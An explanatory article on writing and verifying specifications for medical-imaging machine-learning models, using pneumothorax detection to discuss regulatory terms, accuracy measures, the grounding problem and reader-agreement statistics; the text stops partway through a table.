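# Specifying and verifying clinical concepts for safety-critical machine learning

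## Clinical concepts, learned models and the basic terms

A clinical concept is a finding, diagnosis or measurement that doctors use to describe a patient, such as a broken rib, a collapsed lung or the volume of a kidney. Hospitals use software that recognises such concepts in medical images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first computer-aided diagnosis product for imaging in 1998, for mammograms. In 2022, radiology accounted for 87% of the machine-learning devices the FDA authorised, according to *AI and machine learning in medical imaging* (Samala, Drukker and colleagues, 2024).

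Such software is safety-critical, like train brakes and flight controls, because a wrong output can injure someone. Showing that a safety-critical product is safe usually begins with a specification, a statement of what the product must output for which inputs, precise enough to check. A specification consists of requirements, each a single testable demand with its conditions and tolerance. For example, a requirement might read, "On frontal chest radiographs of adults, the software shall flag at least 90% of pneumothoraces." Whether this requirement can be checked depends on what counts as a pneumothorax and who decides.

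### How a model learns a concept from examples

A digital radiograph is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. An imaging model is a mathematical function that turns this grid into an output, such as a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a finding. The function depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Developers set the parameters by supervised learning. They collect images, label each one, for example as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", and run a training program. The program repeatedly computes the scores for some images, uses a loss function to measure how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A common loss for a yes-or-no finding is −log(s) when the label is "yes" and −log(1 − s) when it is "no", where s is the score and log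 is the natural logarithm. For an image labeled "pneumothorax", the loss is about 0.1 if the score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if the score is 0.1, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the parameters.

No programmer writes down what a pneumothorax is at any step. The model gets the concept only from the labels, which include any disagreement among the people who supplied them, and training favours whatever pattern in the images lowers the loss. This can result in what researchers call shortcut learning. Samala and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depended on breathing tubes in the image when it should have depended on the severity of COVID-19.

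Machine learning is hard to reconcile with established safety engineering. Developers of safety-critical software traditionally follow the V-model: they work down from requirements through design to code, then back up through tests that check each level against its specification. Engineers can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, which they cannot do with a trained network. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee concludes that the established safeguards for ordinary software do not generally fit machine-learning technologies that are "not specification driven". It adds that even zero loss on the training images does not guarantee how a model will perform on new ones, and that nobody can yet inspect the inside of a large model to find its gaps.

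The committee contrasts the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards require of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because the first figure measures errors per image and the second measures failures over time in operation. The committee also holds that tolerable risk varies with the application, and a flag that a radiologist will check anyway may not need a failure rate anywhere near that low. Where a standard does require such a rate, the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

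A manufacturer can still write a specification for a trained model and test the model against it without inspecting its parameters. Such a test depends heavily on how the requirement is worded and on having a reliable reference answer for every test image.

### Pneumothorax on a chest radiograph

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. The air lets the lung shrink away from the ribs, partly or wholly. In an upright patient, the radiologist looks for a thin white line, the edge of the lung, with a darker band outside it where the lung's fine vessels are missing. In a patient lying on their back, the air moves to the front and base of the chest, and the line may not show. The clue may then be an unusually deep, dark angle between the ribs and the diaphragm, which radiologists call the deep sulcus sign.

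Some pneumothoraces are small and heal under observation. Others grow, and if air keeps entering and cannot escape, the pressure can stop the heart from filling. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, count pneumothorax among the immediately life-threatening conditions that a radiograph can reliably show. But a radiograph often waits in a queue, because demand for imaging has outgrown the supply of radiologists. In the 12-hospital system that Huang and colleagues studied, radiologists notified the treating team a median of 24.5 minutes after the examination. The researchers' software, which ran on the same stream of images without alerting anyone, produced its flags after a median of 24 seconds.

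A triage model computes a score for each new radiograph in that queue. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software moves the examination up the radiologist's worklist or sends a notification. The radiologist still reads every image. Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System* describes one product with explicit limits. The software does not direct attention to any part of the image, its results alone are not a basis for a clinical decision, and it does not rule out pneumothorax.

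Those limits belong to the intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what a device is for, which patients it is for and who should use it. Intended uses can differ even between products that detect the same finding. The EFAI software covers patients aged 22 or over and only the posteroanterior view, for which the patient normally stands with the chest against the detector. SmartChest, as cleared by the FDA, covers patients aged 18 or over and also accepts the anteroposterior view, the usual one for people too ill to leave their beds. A radiograph taken in bed in intensive care can therefore fall within the intended use of SmartChest but outside that of EFAI, although both manufacturers say their product detects "pneumothorax".

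### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

Verification means checking that the model meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that a model which meets them serves its clinical purpose in real use. Verifying a model against the invented requirement above means running it on labelled radiographs and checking whether it flags 90% of the pneumothoraces. Validating it means finding out whether patients with a pneumothorax get help sooner once a hospital switches the software on. They might not, for example because the emergency department already reads its images immediately, or because the requirement counted pneumothoraces too small to treat and staff have learned to ignore the alarms. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a randomised trial of triage for suspected lung cancer in which the median time to a CT scan was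 53 days both with and without prioritisation.

Regulators of medical software divide the subject differently. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national authorities, organizes its *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) around three questions. European guidance adopted the scheme with slightly different names, which Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2023) set out in *Expert advice on criteria for the regulatory evaluation of ML and AI*.

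| IMDRF term | European term | Question for a pneumothorax model | Nearest engineering term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Valid clinical association | Does the output correspond to a condition that medicine recognises? | Validation, of the concept itself |
| Analytical validation | Technical performance | Does the software turn radiographs into accurate and reliable flags? | Mostly verification |
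| Clinical validation | Clinical performance | Does using the flags achieve the intended purpose in the intended patients? | Validation |

The term "analytical validation" is misleading. The IMDRF uses it to cover both verification, meaning evidence that the software meets its specifications, and evidence that the specifications match users' needs. Clinical validation does not always require a new study. The IMDRF accepts existing data from studies with the same intended use, and from studies with a different intended use if the manufacturer can justify the extrapolation. The FDA withdrew its adoption of the IMDRF document in January 2026 without giving a reason. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), the withdrawal did not change any submission requirements.

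Machine-learning developers use "validation" in yet another way. They divide their images into a training set, which fixes the parameters, a "validation set", on which they compare versions of the model and choose settings such as the threshold, and a test set. Because they keep the version that does best on the validation set, its score on that set overstates its performance. The score is part of development and is not validation in the regulatory sense. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still a draft in July 2026, advises manufacturers to call this step tuning instead. The agency also wants the test images kept from the developers and, in general, drawn from sites that supplied no development data, which makes the test an external test. If radiographs of the same patient appear in both the development and test data, the test partly measures what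 the model has memorized. Rademakers and colleagues rate a test at the developers' own institution, with the same equipment and the same readers, as weak evidence, though they too call it "internal validation".

### The correct answer and the accuracy measures

Every accuracy figure is based on comparing the model's output with a correct answer. The reference standard is the procedure for supplying that answer. Machine-learning papers often call it ground truth, while the FDA more modestly calls it "the best available representative truth".

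People have used quite different procedures to determine whether a pneumothorax is present. According to Innolitics, three thoracic radiologists supplied the answers for the 613 scans used to test the product qXR-PTX-PE. Huang and colleagues used the final report of the radiologist who read the image during routine work. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, used CT, which images the chest in slices, and counted each half of the chest separately, 114 halves with a pneumothorax and 340 without. CT can reveal air that no reader could find on the radiograph, so the same model can look worse against CT than against a panel of radiologists who read the same radiograph.

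Given a reference standard, sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the model flags, and specificity is the share of images without the finding that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of flags that are correct. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged images that truly lack the finding. The predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of all images that have the finding, and the effect is larger than most people expect. Take 10,000 radiographs with an invented prevalence of 1%, and an invented model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

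| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No flag | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 are true, or about 15%. In symbols, with sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p:

PPV = Se·p / (Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the positive predictive value only to 17%. Raising the specificity to 99% would lift it to 48%, because the false alarms all come from the very large group without the finding. At a prevalence of 20%, 82% of the original model's alarms would be correct. The negative predictive value in the table is 99.9%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

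The mix of cases in a test set seldom matches what hospitals see. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook for regulatory professionals, lists a cleared pneumothorax triage product, BriefCase, with a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8% on 619 radiographs, of which 139 (22%) showed pneumothorax. At that prevalence, about 75% of the product's alarms were correct. At a prevalence of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 9% correct. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, the reported prevalence of any abnormality on chest radiographs ranges from 1% to 20%, and a single finding is less common than all findings combined.

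Predictive value also depends on how the concept is worded, as counts from Huang and colleagues show. Their software flagged 78 of 97,651 radiographs. According to the radiologists' final reports, 56 of the flagged images contained a pneumothorax, a predictive value of 72%. However, the researchers were looking for an unexpected pneumothorax that led the radiologist to notify the treating team. Only 24 of the same 78 flagged images met this narrower definition, a predictive value of 31%. The software missed nine of the 33 radiographs that met it, and in eight of those nine the radiologist had qualified the finding as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain".

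These figures all hold at one threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, and models can differ widely in how they balance the two. In *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, one AI model found 57% of the pneumothoraces with a precision of 66%, while another found 88% with a precision of 55%. Half of the 2,000 images showed a pneumothorax, so flagging every image would have given a precision of 50%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, 1 − specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. BriefCase had an AUC of 0.969 in its test. AUC is useful for comparing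 models, but a hospital runs its software at one threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee acceptable sensitivity and specificity at that threshold.

Some models draw an outline instead of answering yes or no, for example around a kidney whose volume a doctor wants to know. The Dice score is twice the area of overlap between the model's region and the reference region, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and the same shift lowers it more for a thin shape than for a wide one. In an invented example, the reference region is a strip of air 100 pixels long and 4 wide, and the model draws the same strip shifted 2 pixels across its width. The Dice score is 0.5. The same shift on a region 40 pixels wide gives 0.95. The model has the area exactly right in both cases, so one Dice tolerance cannot sensibly be used for both a rim of air and a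 kidney.

### From intended use to monitoring

An imaging model's life cycle begins when the manufacturer states the intended use. The evidence at this stage consists of arguments about whether anyone can state the clinical concept precisely enough. The next stage is preparing the images and their labels, and reader-agreement studies measure how often doctors give the same answer. Engineering case studies show how teams have turned a clinical purpose into written requirements. After training and tuning the model, developers can verify it with mathematical proofs, which cover every input in a stated range, and with tests on stored images, which cover only the images in the set. Validation requires clinical trials and reader studies, in which doctors interpret images with and without the software. Samala and colleagues warn that a system can pass all the conventional tests in a controlled environment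 and still not be ready for clinical use. After release, the evidence comes from monitoring studies and incident records, which are needed because scanners and patient populations change, a problem that engineers call drift. Rademakers and colleagues hold that only long-term monitoring in routine use can supply the necessary evidence of accurate clinical performance.

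## Arguments about which medical concepts can be specified

Safety engineers disagree about whether anyone can completely specify something that people recognise by eye. Most of the argument comes from the car industry, where the standard example is the pedestrian. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed the software requirements of ISO 26262, a prominent safety standard for road vehicles, to see which a learned component could meet. The standard assumes that engineers can state each safety requirement completely. Salay and Czarnecki argue that engineers cannot do this for "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", because nobody can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian.

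Salay and Czarnecki counted how many of the methods recommended by the standard are usable with and without a specification, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, only about half of the testing methods are usable, even if engineers can read how the component works. If the component has a specification but nobody can read how it works, as with a neural network, 97% of the testing methods are usable but only 26% of the design review methods. The count does not measure how much each method contributes to safety, but it suggests that a specification is worth writing even for a network that nobody can inspect.

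### The grounding problem

A pedestrian detector is a function from images to "yes" or "no". Engineers can specify part of this function by stating conditions. The answer must be "yes" if an image meets a sufficient condition and "no" if it fails a necessary one. Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition is a standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all suitably connected. Their necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet. These conditions leave some images undecided. For example, a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian but does not meet the sufficient condition, and a dustbin meets the necessary condition but is not a pedestrian.

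Salay and Czarnecki then write the sufficient condition in formal logic. Slightly simplified, it reads:

Ped(I) ≡ image I contains l, l′, t, a, a′ and h such that Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′), Head(h), all are connected, l ≠ l′ and a ≠ a′

The formula is exact, but an engineer cannot work out whether it is true of a particular image. That requires knowing which groups of pixels are legs, and "leg" has no definition in pixels. A leg may be in trousers, under a skirt or half behind a parked car. Defining "leg" through "knee" and "foot" doesn't help, because those words have no definition in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest specification languages built on visual parts instead of words, but their own example of such a language still needs some training on images.

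Descriptions of a pneumothorax have the same problem, because "line" and "vessel" are not defined in terms of brightness values either. A fold of skin pressed against the detector can produce a line that looks much like the edge of a lung.

The pedestrian example contains two separate difficulties. The first is deciding what counts as a pedestrian. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept*, ask whether a person riding, carrying or standing on a bicycle is one. A committee could settle that question by picking an answer. The second difficulty is stating how pedestrians look in pixels, which a committee cannot settle that way. Medical committees have already decided a good deal about what counts as an instance of a medical concept, but they are no closer to defining those concepts in pixels.

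Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a concept that is hard to specify by requiring more than they need. The requirement "detect obstacles within 10 meters" covers every pedestrian in that range, and engineers can specify it precisely because lidar and radar can measure whether something is in the way. Where such a requirement is good enough, Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to program the component rather than train it. The obstacle requirement is good enough for a car that only has to avoid whatever is in front of it, but not for one that must hit one of two obstacles and needs to know which is a person. A hospital could similarly move every chest radiograph from the trauma unit to the top of the worklist without defining pneumothorax, but a patient with a pneumothorax might then wait behind all the other trauma patients.

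### Partial specification from domain knowledge

*Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components* (Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proposed writing down what people already know about a hard concept and using the result to find gaps in the training data and the model. Barzamini and colleagues tried this for "pedestrian" in their 2021 study. They searched books, dictionaries and other sources for related words and found 3,273 terms, of which 1,207 were distinct. They kept roughly the top quarter by similarity of meaning, which was computed from the words that appear near each term in large collections of text, and arranged these terms in a hierarchy. The hierarchy included "wheelchair", but most of the commonly used pedestrian data sets had no wheelchairs. The researchers collected pictures of pedestrians in wheelchairs, retrained a detector and found that its accuracy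 improved.

*Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification* (Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues, 2022) compares adding pictures chosen to fill such gaps with adding pictures at random, since more pictures of any kind might have helped. It reports that the chosen pictures did better. This result supports the best argument for partial specification, which is that it can expose a dangerous omission even when nobody has a complete definition.

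Its main weakness is the source of the knowledge. Words that occur in similar contexts need not describe the same people. In the 2022 study, "motorist" scored higher for similarity to "pedestrian" (0.41) than "handicapped" did (0.30), although a disabled person on the pavement is a pedestrian and a person driving a car is not. Dictionaries are not much better. WordNet, a lexical database, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot", which leaves out wheelchair users. Somebody has to decide case by case who counts as a pedestrian, and the study found no reasonably complete document that sets this out.

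Berry raises a more basic objection in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*. Rahimi and colleagues gave the example of requiring a detector to recognise pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and in a wheelchair. Berry does not see why this should be easier to verify than the requirements it was meant to improve on. He is right about the definitions, since "wheelchair" is no better defined than "pedestrian". But a tester who reads the longer wording at least knows to collect pictures of wheelchair users and report results for them separately.

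Another kind of partial specification does not describe the concept at all. Salay and Czarnecki define an invariant as a change g to the image that must leave the output of the function F the same:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

A pedestrian detector's output should stay the same when the picture moves one pixel to the right. An engineer can check this on any image by running the detector twice, without knowing whether the image contains a pedestrian. Other changes to the image should change the output in a stated way. If a model reports the side of a pneumothorax, for example, mirroring the radiograph should swap left and right in its report. Such rules are easy to check but do not demand much, because a model that never flags anything satisfies every invariant. Choosing the changes also takes medical knowledge. Seemingly harmless cropping at the top of a radiograph may remove a pneumothorax,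 because the air usually collects there in an upright patient.

*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) suggests using causal models, which record what influences what, to turn such knowledge into requirements for the data. A causal model for pneumothorax might start from the patient's posture, which affects where the air goes and therefore what the image shows. Developers could then derive the requirement that the data include images of patients standing and of patients lying down. The paper presents the idea as a vision, not an established method.

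### The data set as the specification

Some software engineers think that the labelled examples are the specification, or a large part of it. According to Berry, Kästner holds that preparing the training data is a form of requirements work, and that checking the data with the customer is validation. The best argument for this view is that experts can label images correctly even when they cannot explain how, so the examples contain distinctions that nobody has put into words. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports that interviewees found it hard to fix data classes and accuracy levels in advance, and concludes that companies need to work them out step by step with their data suppliers.

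The main weakness is that a data set is finite. Unlike a specification, it does not cover images that nobody has taken yet, except through what people assume about images similar to its own. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) examines a common form of this assumption, in which researchers require the model to give the same output for all images within a small distance of each labelled image. That distance has to be smaller than the smallest change that fools the model. But an ordinary new image can be much further than that from the nearest training image, in which case the requirement does not cover it.

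A second problem is that if the data set is the specification, none of its labels can be wrong. Suppose a reader labels a skin fold as a pneumothorax. Any radiologist would call this a mistake, but that judgment depends on whether there was air around the patient's lung, which is a fact outside the data set. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accordingly treats accuracy on a data set as a measurable proxy for what developers really want.

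Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), who include engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, accept in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data can be part of a specification, but say the specification is then complete only if the data represent the real environment. They consider this unlikely or even theoretically impossible for a moving scene recorded by a camera. They are more hopeful about mammograms and cite a collection of nearly 90,000. The images all show the same part of the body after careful calibration, and they differ mainly in the patient's age, genetics, body size and habits, and in whether cancer is present. Developers can sample deliberately across such factors. Chest radiographs also show one part of the body, although those taken at the bedside vary more in posture and exposure.

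Developers can also specify how people should label the images. According to *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), poorly specified data and annotations make safety-critical software harder to verify. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) offers a template with separate entries for standard cases, edge cases and cases that annotators should exclude. One edge case is a pedestrian's reflection, which looks like a person. The researchers tried the template on one automotive example and compared it with 18 known types of annotation error. The results are evidence that the template addresses the right errors, but they don't yet show that annotators who use it make fewer of them.

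Berry proposes specifying the performance instead of the concept, by stating the measures, their acceptable values and the context of use. The acceptable values depend on the context, even when the task is the same. He imagines software that searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign, and returns 400 images, 190 of them correct. It has found 95% of the images with stop signs, with a precision of 47.5%. If people check the 400 images before using them, the false ones take only some time to discard. In a self-driving car, the same precision would cause many unnecessary stops and possibly rear-end collisions. A triage model for pneumothorax is closer to the checked search, since a radiologist reads every image anyway.

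This approach makes the grounding problem much less pressing, because nobody has to describe a stop sign. However, Berry computes his measures against a "gold set" of images that people have classified by hand. This works well for stop signs, which Berry thinks people recognise about 99% of the time, but less well for a finding on which experts often disagree. On such a finding, a model that outperformed the experts would appear to make mistakes.

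### What medicine has that the pedestrian case lacks

Professional bodies maintain written vocabularies for medicine. The Fleischner Society, an international group of specialists in chest imaging, publishes a glossary whose current version is Bankier (2024), *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*. It replaces the versions of 1984, 1996 and 2008 and concentrates on terms that are clinically important or that readers may find vague or ambiguous. The society revised it partly because the use of some terms had changed or become inconsistent, so a specification that relies on the glossary should name the edition. According to AuntMinnie's *Fleischner Society updates thoracic imaging glossary of terms*, the definitions are meant as a consensus proposal, not as strict rules, so a manufacturer that wants a strict rule has to add it.

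The American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) prescribes the words for describing a mass, such as "spiculated" for one with lines radiating from its edge, and numbered categories that correspond to recommended next steps. Much research on mammography software uses the fifth edition, from 2013, and here too a specification should name the edition. RadElement, an online registry run by the college and the Radiological Society of North America, stores machine-readable questions for radiology reports and their permitted answers. Its entries are added individually and it has no overall edition, so a specification has to cite the entry and its version.

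These vocabularies help to decide what counts, and Barzamini and colleagues could find no such help for pedestrians. They do not solve the grounding problem, because "spiculated" depends on "mass" and "line", just as "pedestrian" depends on "torso" and "leg".

Measurement profiles go further by stating how precise a measurement is and what the scanner, software and staff must do to achieve that precision. The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), which the Radiological Society of North America founded in 2007, wrote such profiles for measurements like tumour volume. The Quantitative Medical Imaging Coalition has since taken over this work. As with RadElement, each profile has its own version.

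The error usually comes from repeated measurements. Suppose that someone measures an unchanged organ many times and the results have a standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of √2·σ, and 95% of such differences lie within

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

If σ were 5 ml, for example, two measurements of the same kidney would usually differ by less than 14 ml. A doctor who saw a larger difference could be fairly confident that the kidney had changed. A manufacturer can make this limit a requirement, and a tester can check it by scanning volunteers twice on the same day.

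The other advantage of medicine is that a second test can often confirm a finding. CT can show whether there is air around a lung, and a pathologist can examine tissue from a suspicious lump under a microscope. Hospitals order CT scans and biopsies as part of normal care and keep the results. Someone could in principle also walk up to a shape in the road to see whether it is a person, but hardly anybody does this for millions of video frames.

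### Three kinds of clinical concept

Clinical concepts fall roughly into three kinds, depending on what determines the correct answer. Measured quantities have a numerical value whose error can be estimated. Independently confirmed findings can be checked with a test that does not rely on the model's input image. Reader-defined findings have no such test, so the correct answer is whatever qualified readers agree on.

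Kidney volume is a measured quantity. A quick estimate treats the kidney as an ellipsoid, with a volume of π/6 × length × width × depth. A kidney measuring 11 × 5 × 5 cm, for example, would have an estimated volume of 144 ml. A more accurate method is to outline the kidney on each slice of a scan and add up the volume inside the outlines. Testers can check either method on a plastic model of known volume. However, people must still agree on what counts as part of the kidney. Including the fat and the urine-collecting cavity at its centre gives a larger volume. For a patient whose kidneys are full of cysts, the doctor normally wants the cysts included. A written convention can settle these choices, so kidney volume still counts as a measured quantity.

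Breast cancer can be confirmed independently of the scans, at least in women who have a biopsy. Barzamini and colleagues mention tumours alongside pedestrians because diagnostic software learns the difference between benign and malignant only from a collection of scans. A pathologist, however, can tell them apart by examining tissue. Women whose mammograms look normal are harder to classify because they don't have biopsies, so researchers usually wait to see whether a cancer appears. If it appears after 18 months, the mammogram counts as a missed cancer under a two-year rule and as a correct negative under a one-year rule. Pathologists also disagree about some borderline lesions, and the diagnosis of those again depends on agreement among readers, in this case readers of microscope slides.

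"Pneumonia on a radiograph" is a reader-defined finding. Pneumonia is an infection of the lung, which doctors diagnose from symptoms, laboratory tests and images together. The radiograph shows only a pale area where the lung should be dark, and fluid, bleeding or a tumour can cause a similar one. CT can confirm the pale area but often cannot show that an infection caused it, and laboratory tests often fail to find the organism. A developer could instead specify "a pale area in the lung, confirmed by CT", which would be an independently confirmed finding but would no longer be pneumonia.

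Pneumothorax belongs to two of the kinds, depending on the wording. "Air between the lung and the chest wall" is an independently confirmed finding, because CT can show whether the air is there. "A pneumothorax visible on this radiograph" is a reader-defined finding, because it depends on what a reader can see on the radiograph, which a CT cannot establish. If only the CT shows a small pocket of air, the first finding is present and the second is absent. The classification therefore applies to a specific wording rather than to a disease name, and a manufacturer has to choose the wording before anyone can say what kind of evidence is needed.

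### Pneumothorax at four levels of precision

The table starts with the bare term and makes the requirement more precise in three steps. Each row keeps the wording of the rows above it. The 10 mm and two-hour figures are invented.

| Level | Wording | What a tester can now check | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare term | The software shall flag radiographs that show a pneumothorax. | Obvious cases | Who decides, and what counts |
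| 2. Boundary cases | Air together with fluid, air trapped in a pocket and air left around a chest drain count. Skin folds, air-filled spaces inside the lung and air under the skin do not. | Whether the labels follow the rules, and how the software does on each group | How much air is enough, and on which images |
| 3. Minimum size and view | The requirement applies to posteroanterior radiographs of standing adults with a gap of at least 10 mm between the lung edge and the chest wall, at the widest point. | Age and view, from the patient's records, and the size of the gap, with a ruler on the screen | Whether the line is really the edge of the lung |
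| 4. Confirming test | A CT scan within two hours confirms the air, and nobody inserts or removes a drain between the two images. | Errors that every reader of the radiograph would also make | Patients who had no CT, and what a lung edge is in pixels |

At level 1, two hospitals could test the same software on the same images and reach different results without either making a mistake, because one might count the air that remains around a chest drain and the other might not. The list at level 2 removes this ambiguity and also lets testers say that a label is wrong because it breaks a written rule. Peng and colleagues' template requires this kind of list, and the skin fold here corresponds to the pedestrian's reflection there.

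A level 3 requirement that sets a minimum size must state where to measure. The British Thoracic Society's 2010 guideline defined a large pneumothorax as a gap of at least 2 cm at the level of the hilum, where the vessels enter the lung. The American College of Chest Physicians' 2001 statement defined it as a gap of at least 3 cm between the top of the lung and the top of the chest cavity. The same pneumothorax could therefore be large under one definition and small under the other. The requirement also needs a tolerance. If two people's measurements of the same gap often differ by 2 mm, a gap of 9 mm is hard to tell from one of 11 mm, so testers should report cases near the limit separately.

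Restricting the requirement to standing patients makes it easier to check but less useful. Many of the patients at greatest risk are lying down in intensive care, and their radiographs may show no gap to measure. These patients need a separate requirement, based for example on the deep sulcus sign, and probably a different reference standard.

The CT scan at level 4 catches mistakes that a panel of radiologists would share, such as a skin fold they all misread. But doctors order CTs for patients who are sicker or harder to diagnose, so the test cases no longer resemble the whole queue. The patient also usually lies down for the CT, which shifts the air, so the tester has to measure the gap on the radiograph and use the CT only to confirm that the air is there. This leaves a third group of patients, who have air on the CT but a gap of less than 10 mm, or no gap, on the radiograph. The requirement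 should explicitly allow the software to give either output for these patients, or testers will count them in different ways.

Level 4 also departs from the form of Salay and Czarnecki's specifications, whose conditions relate an image to an output, because the CT condition is about the patient. If two radiographs are practically identical, but one shows a lung edge and the other a skin fold in the same place, a model that sees only the radiographs will give both nearly the same score and so get one of them wrong at almost any threshold. A manufacturer can reasonably promise to flag a certain percentage of CT-confirmed pneumothoraces, but not all of them.

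Even at level 4, "lung edge" is not defined in terms of pixels. A hospital can still collect several hundred confirmed cases and count how many the software flags, because a person finds the lung edge in each image. A mathematical proof covering all possible radiographs cannot rely on a person to do this, so it would need the lung edge defined as a condition on pixel brightness.

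## Reader-agreement studies and the precision of labels

Even the most precise pneumothorax requirement needs a person to find the edge of the lung on each test image, and two competent radiologists sometimes disagree. How often they disagree measures how precise the concept is in practice, much as repeated scans measure the precision of a kidney volume. Disagreement also limits what a manufacturer can sensibly promise. If two radiologists agree on only half of the pneumothoraces that either of them marks, a test against one radiologist's labels cannot show that software finds 99% of pneumothoraces.

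### Cohen's kappa and the prevalence-adjusted version

The share of images on which two readers agree is a flattering measure when the finding is rare. Two people who each marked 7% of the images at random, without looking, would agree on about 87% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of agreement. Pe is the share that would arise by chance if both readers marked images as often as they really did, but independently of each other. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. In an invented example, two readers look at 1,000 images:

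| | Reader B marks | Reader B does not mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A marks | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Reader A does not mark | 30 | 900 | 930 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The readers agree on 940 images, so Po is 0.94. Each marks 7% of the images, so Pe is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87, and kappa is 0.54. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets Pe at 0.5 regardless of how many images each reader marks. The formula then simplifies to 2Po − 1, which gives 0.88.

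The two values differ because they compare the same 60 disagreements with different estimates of how many would occur by chance. Random marking at the readers' own rates would produce about 130, and 60 is 46% of that. Tossing coins would produce 500, and 60 is 12% of that.

Ordinary kappa falls when a finding is rare, even if the readers are as careful as before, which is the usual argument for the adjusted version. But the adjusted version has a worse fault when the labels are meant for testing a detector, because the 900 images that neither reader marked keep it high even if the readers disagree about almost all the rest. A useful third figure is positive agreement, which is twice the number of images both readers marked, divided by the total number of marks. This is the Dice score applied to sets of images, and here it is 80/140, or 0.57.

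Real data show the same gap. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022), in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, had six radiologists in Copenhagen label 100 chest radiographs. For pneumothorax, the adjusted kappa across all six was 0.83 and the positive agreement was 0.53. For tuberculosis, the adjusted kappa was 0.99 and the positive agreement was zero, because one radiologist marked one image and nobody else marked any. The figures that Li and colleagues give for pairs of radiologists also imply how many pneumothoraces each pair had in common, and from that one can work out Cohen's kappa:

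| Pair | Images each marked as pneumothorax | Images both marked | Cohen's kappa | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 years' experience | 5 and 8 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 3–10 years | 11 and 10 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| More than 10 years | 10 and 9 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

The least and most experienced pairs have the same adjusted kappa, even though one pair shared two of 11 images and the other shared five of 14. These numbers are too small to rank the pairs by skill, but they are a reason to be wary of any paper that reports only adjusted kappa.

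### Single readers, votes and discussion

Developers often use a panel of three readers instead of one to try to get better labels. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested whether a second panel would produce the same labels as the first. They took 1,100 frontal chest radiographs from five Indian hospitals and divided nine US board-certified radiologists into two groups. Three radiologists from each group read every image for six findings. Each panel of three then discussed its disagreements anonymously in writing.

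The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It is close to Cohen's kappa (0.54 for the invented table above) but can be used when different images have different readers. In the table, "any reader" means the panel's answer is yes if at least one of its three members marked the finding.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
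|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
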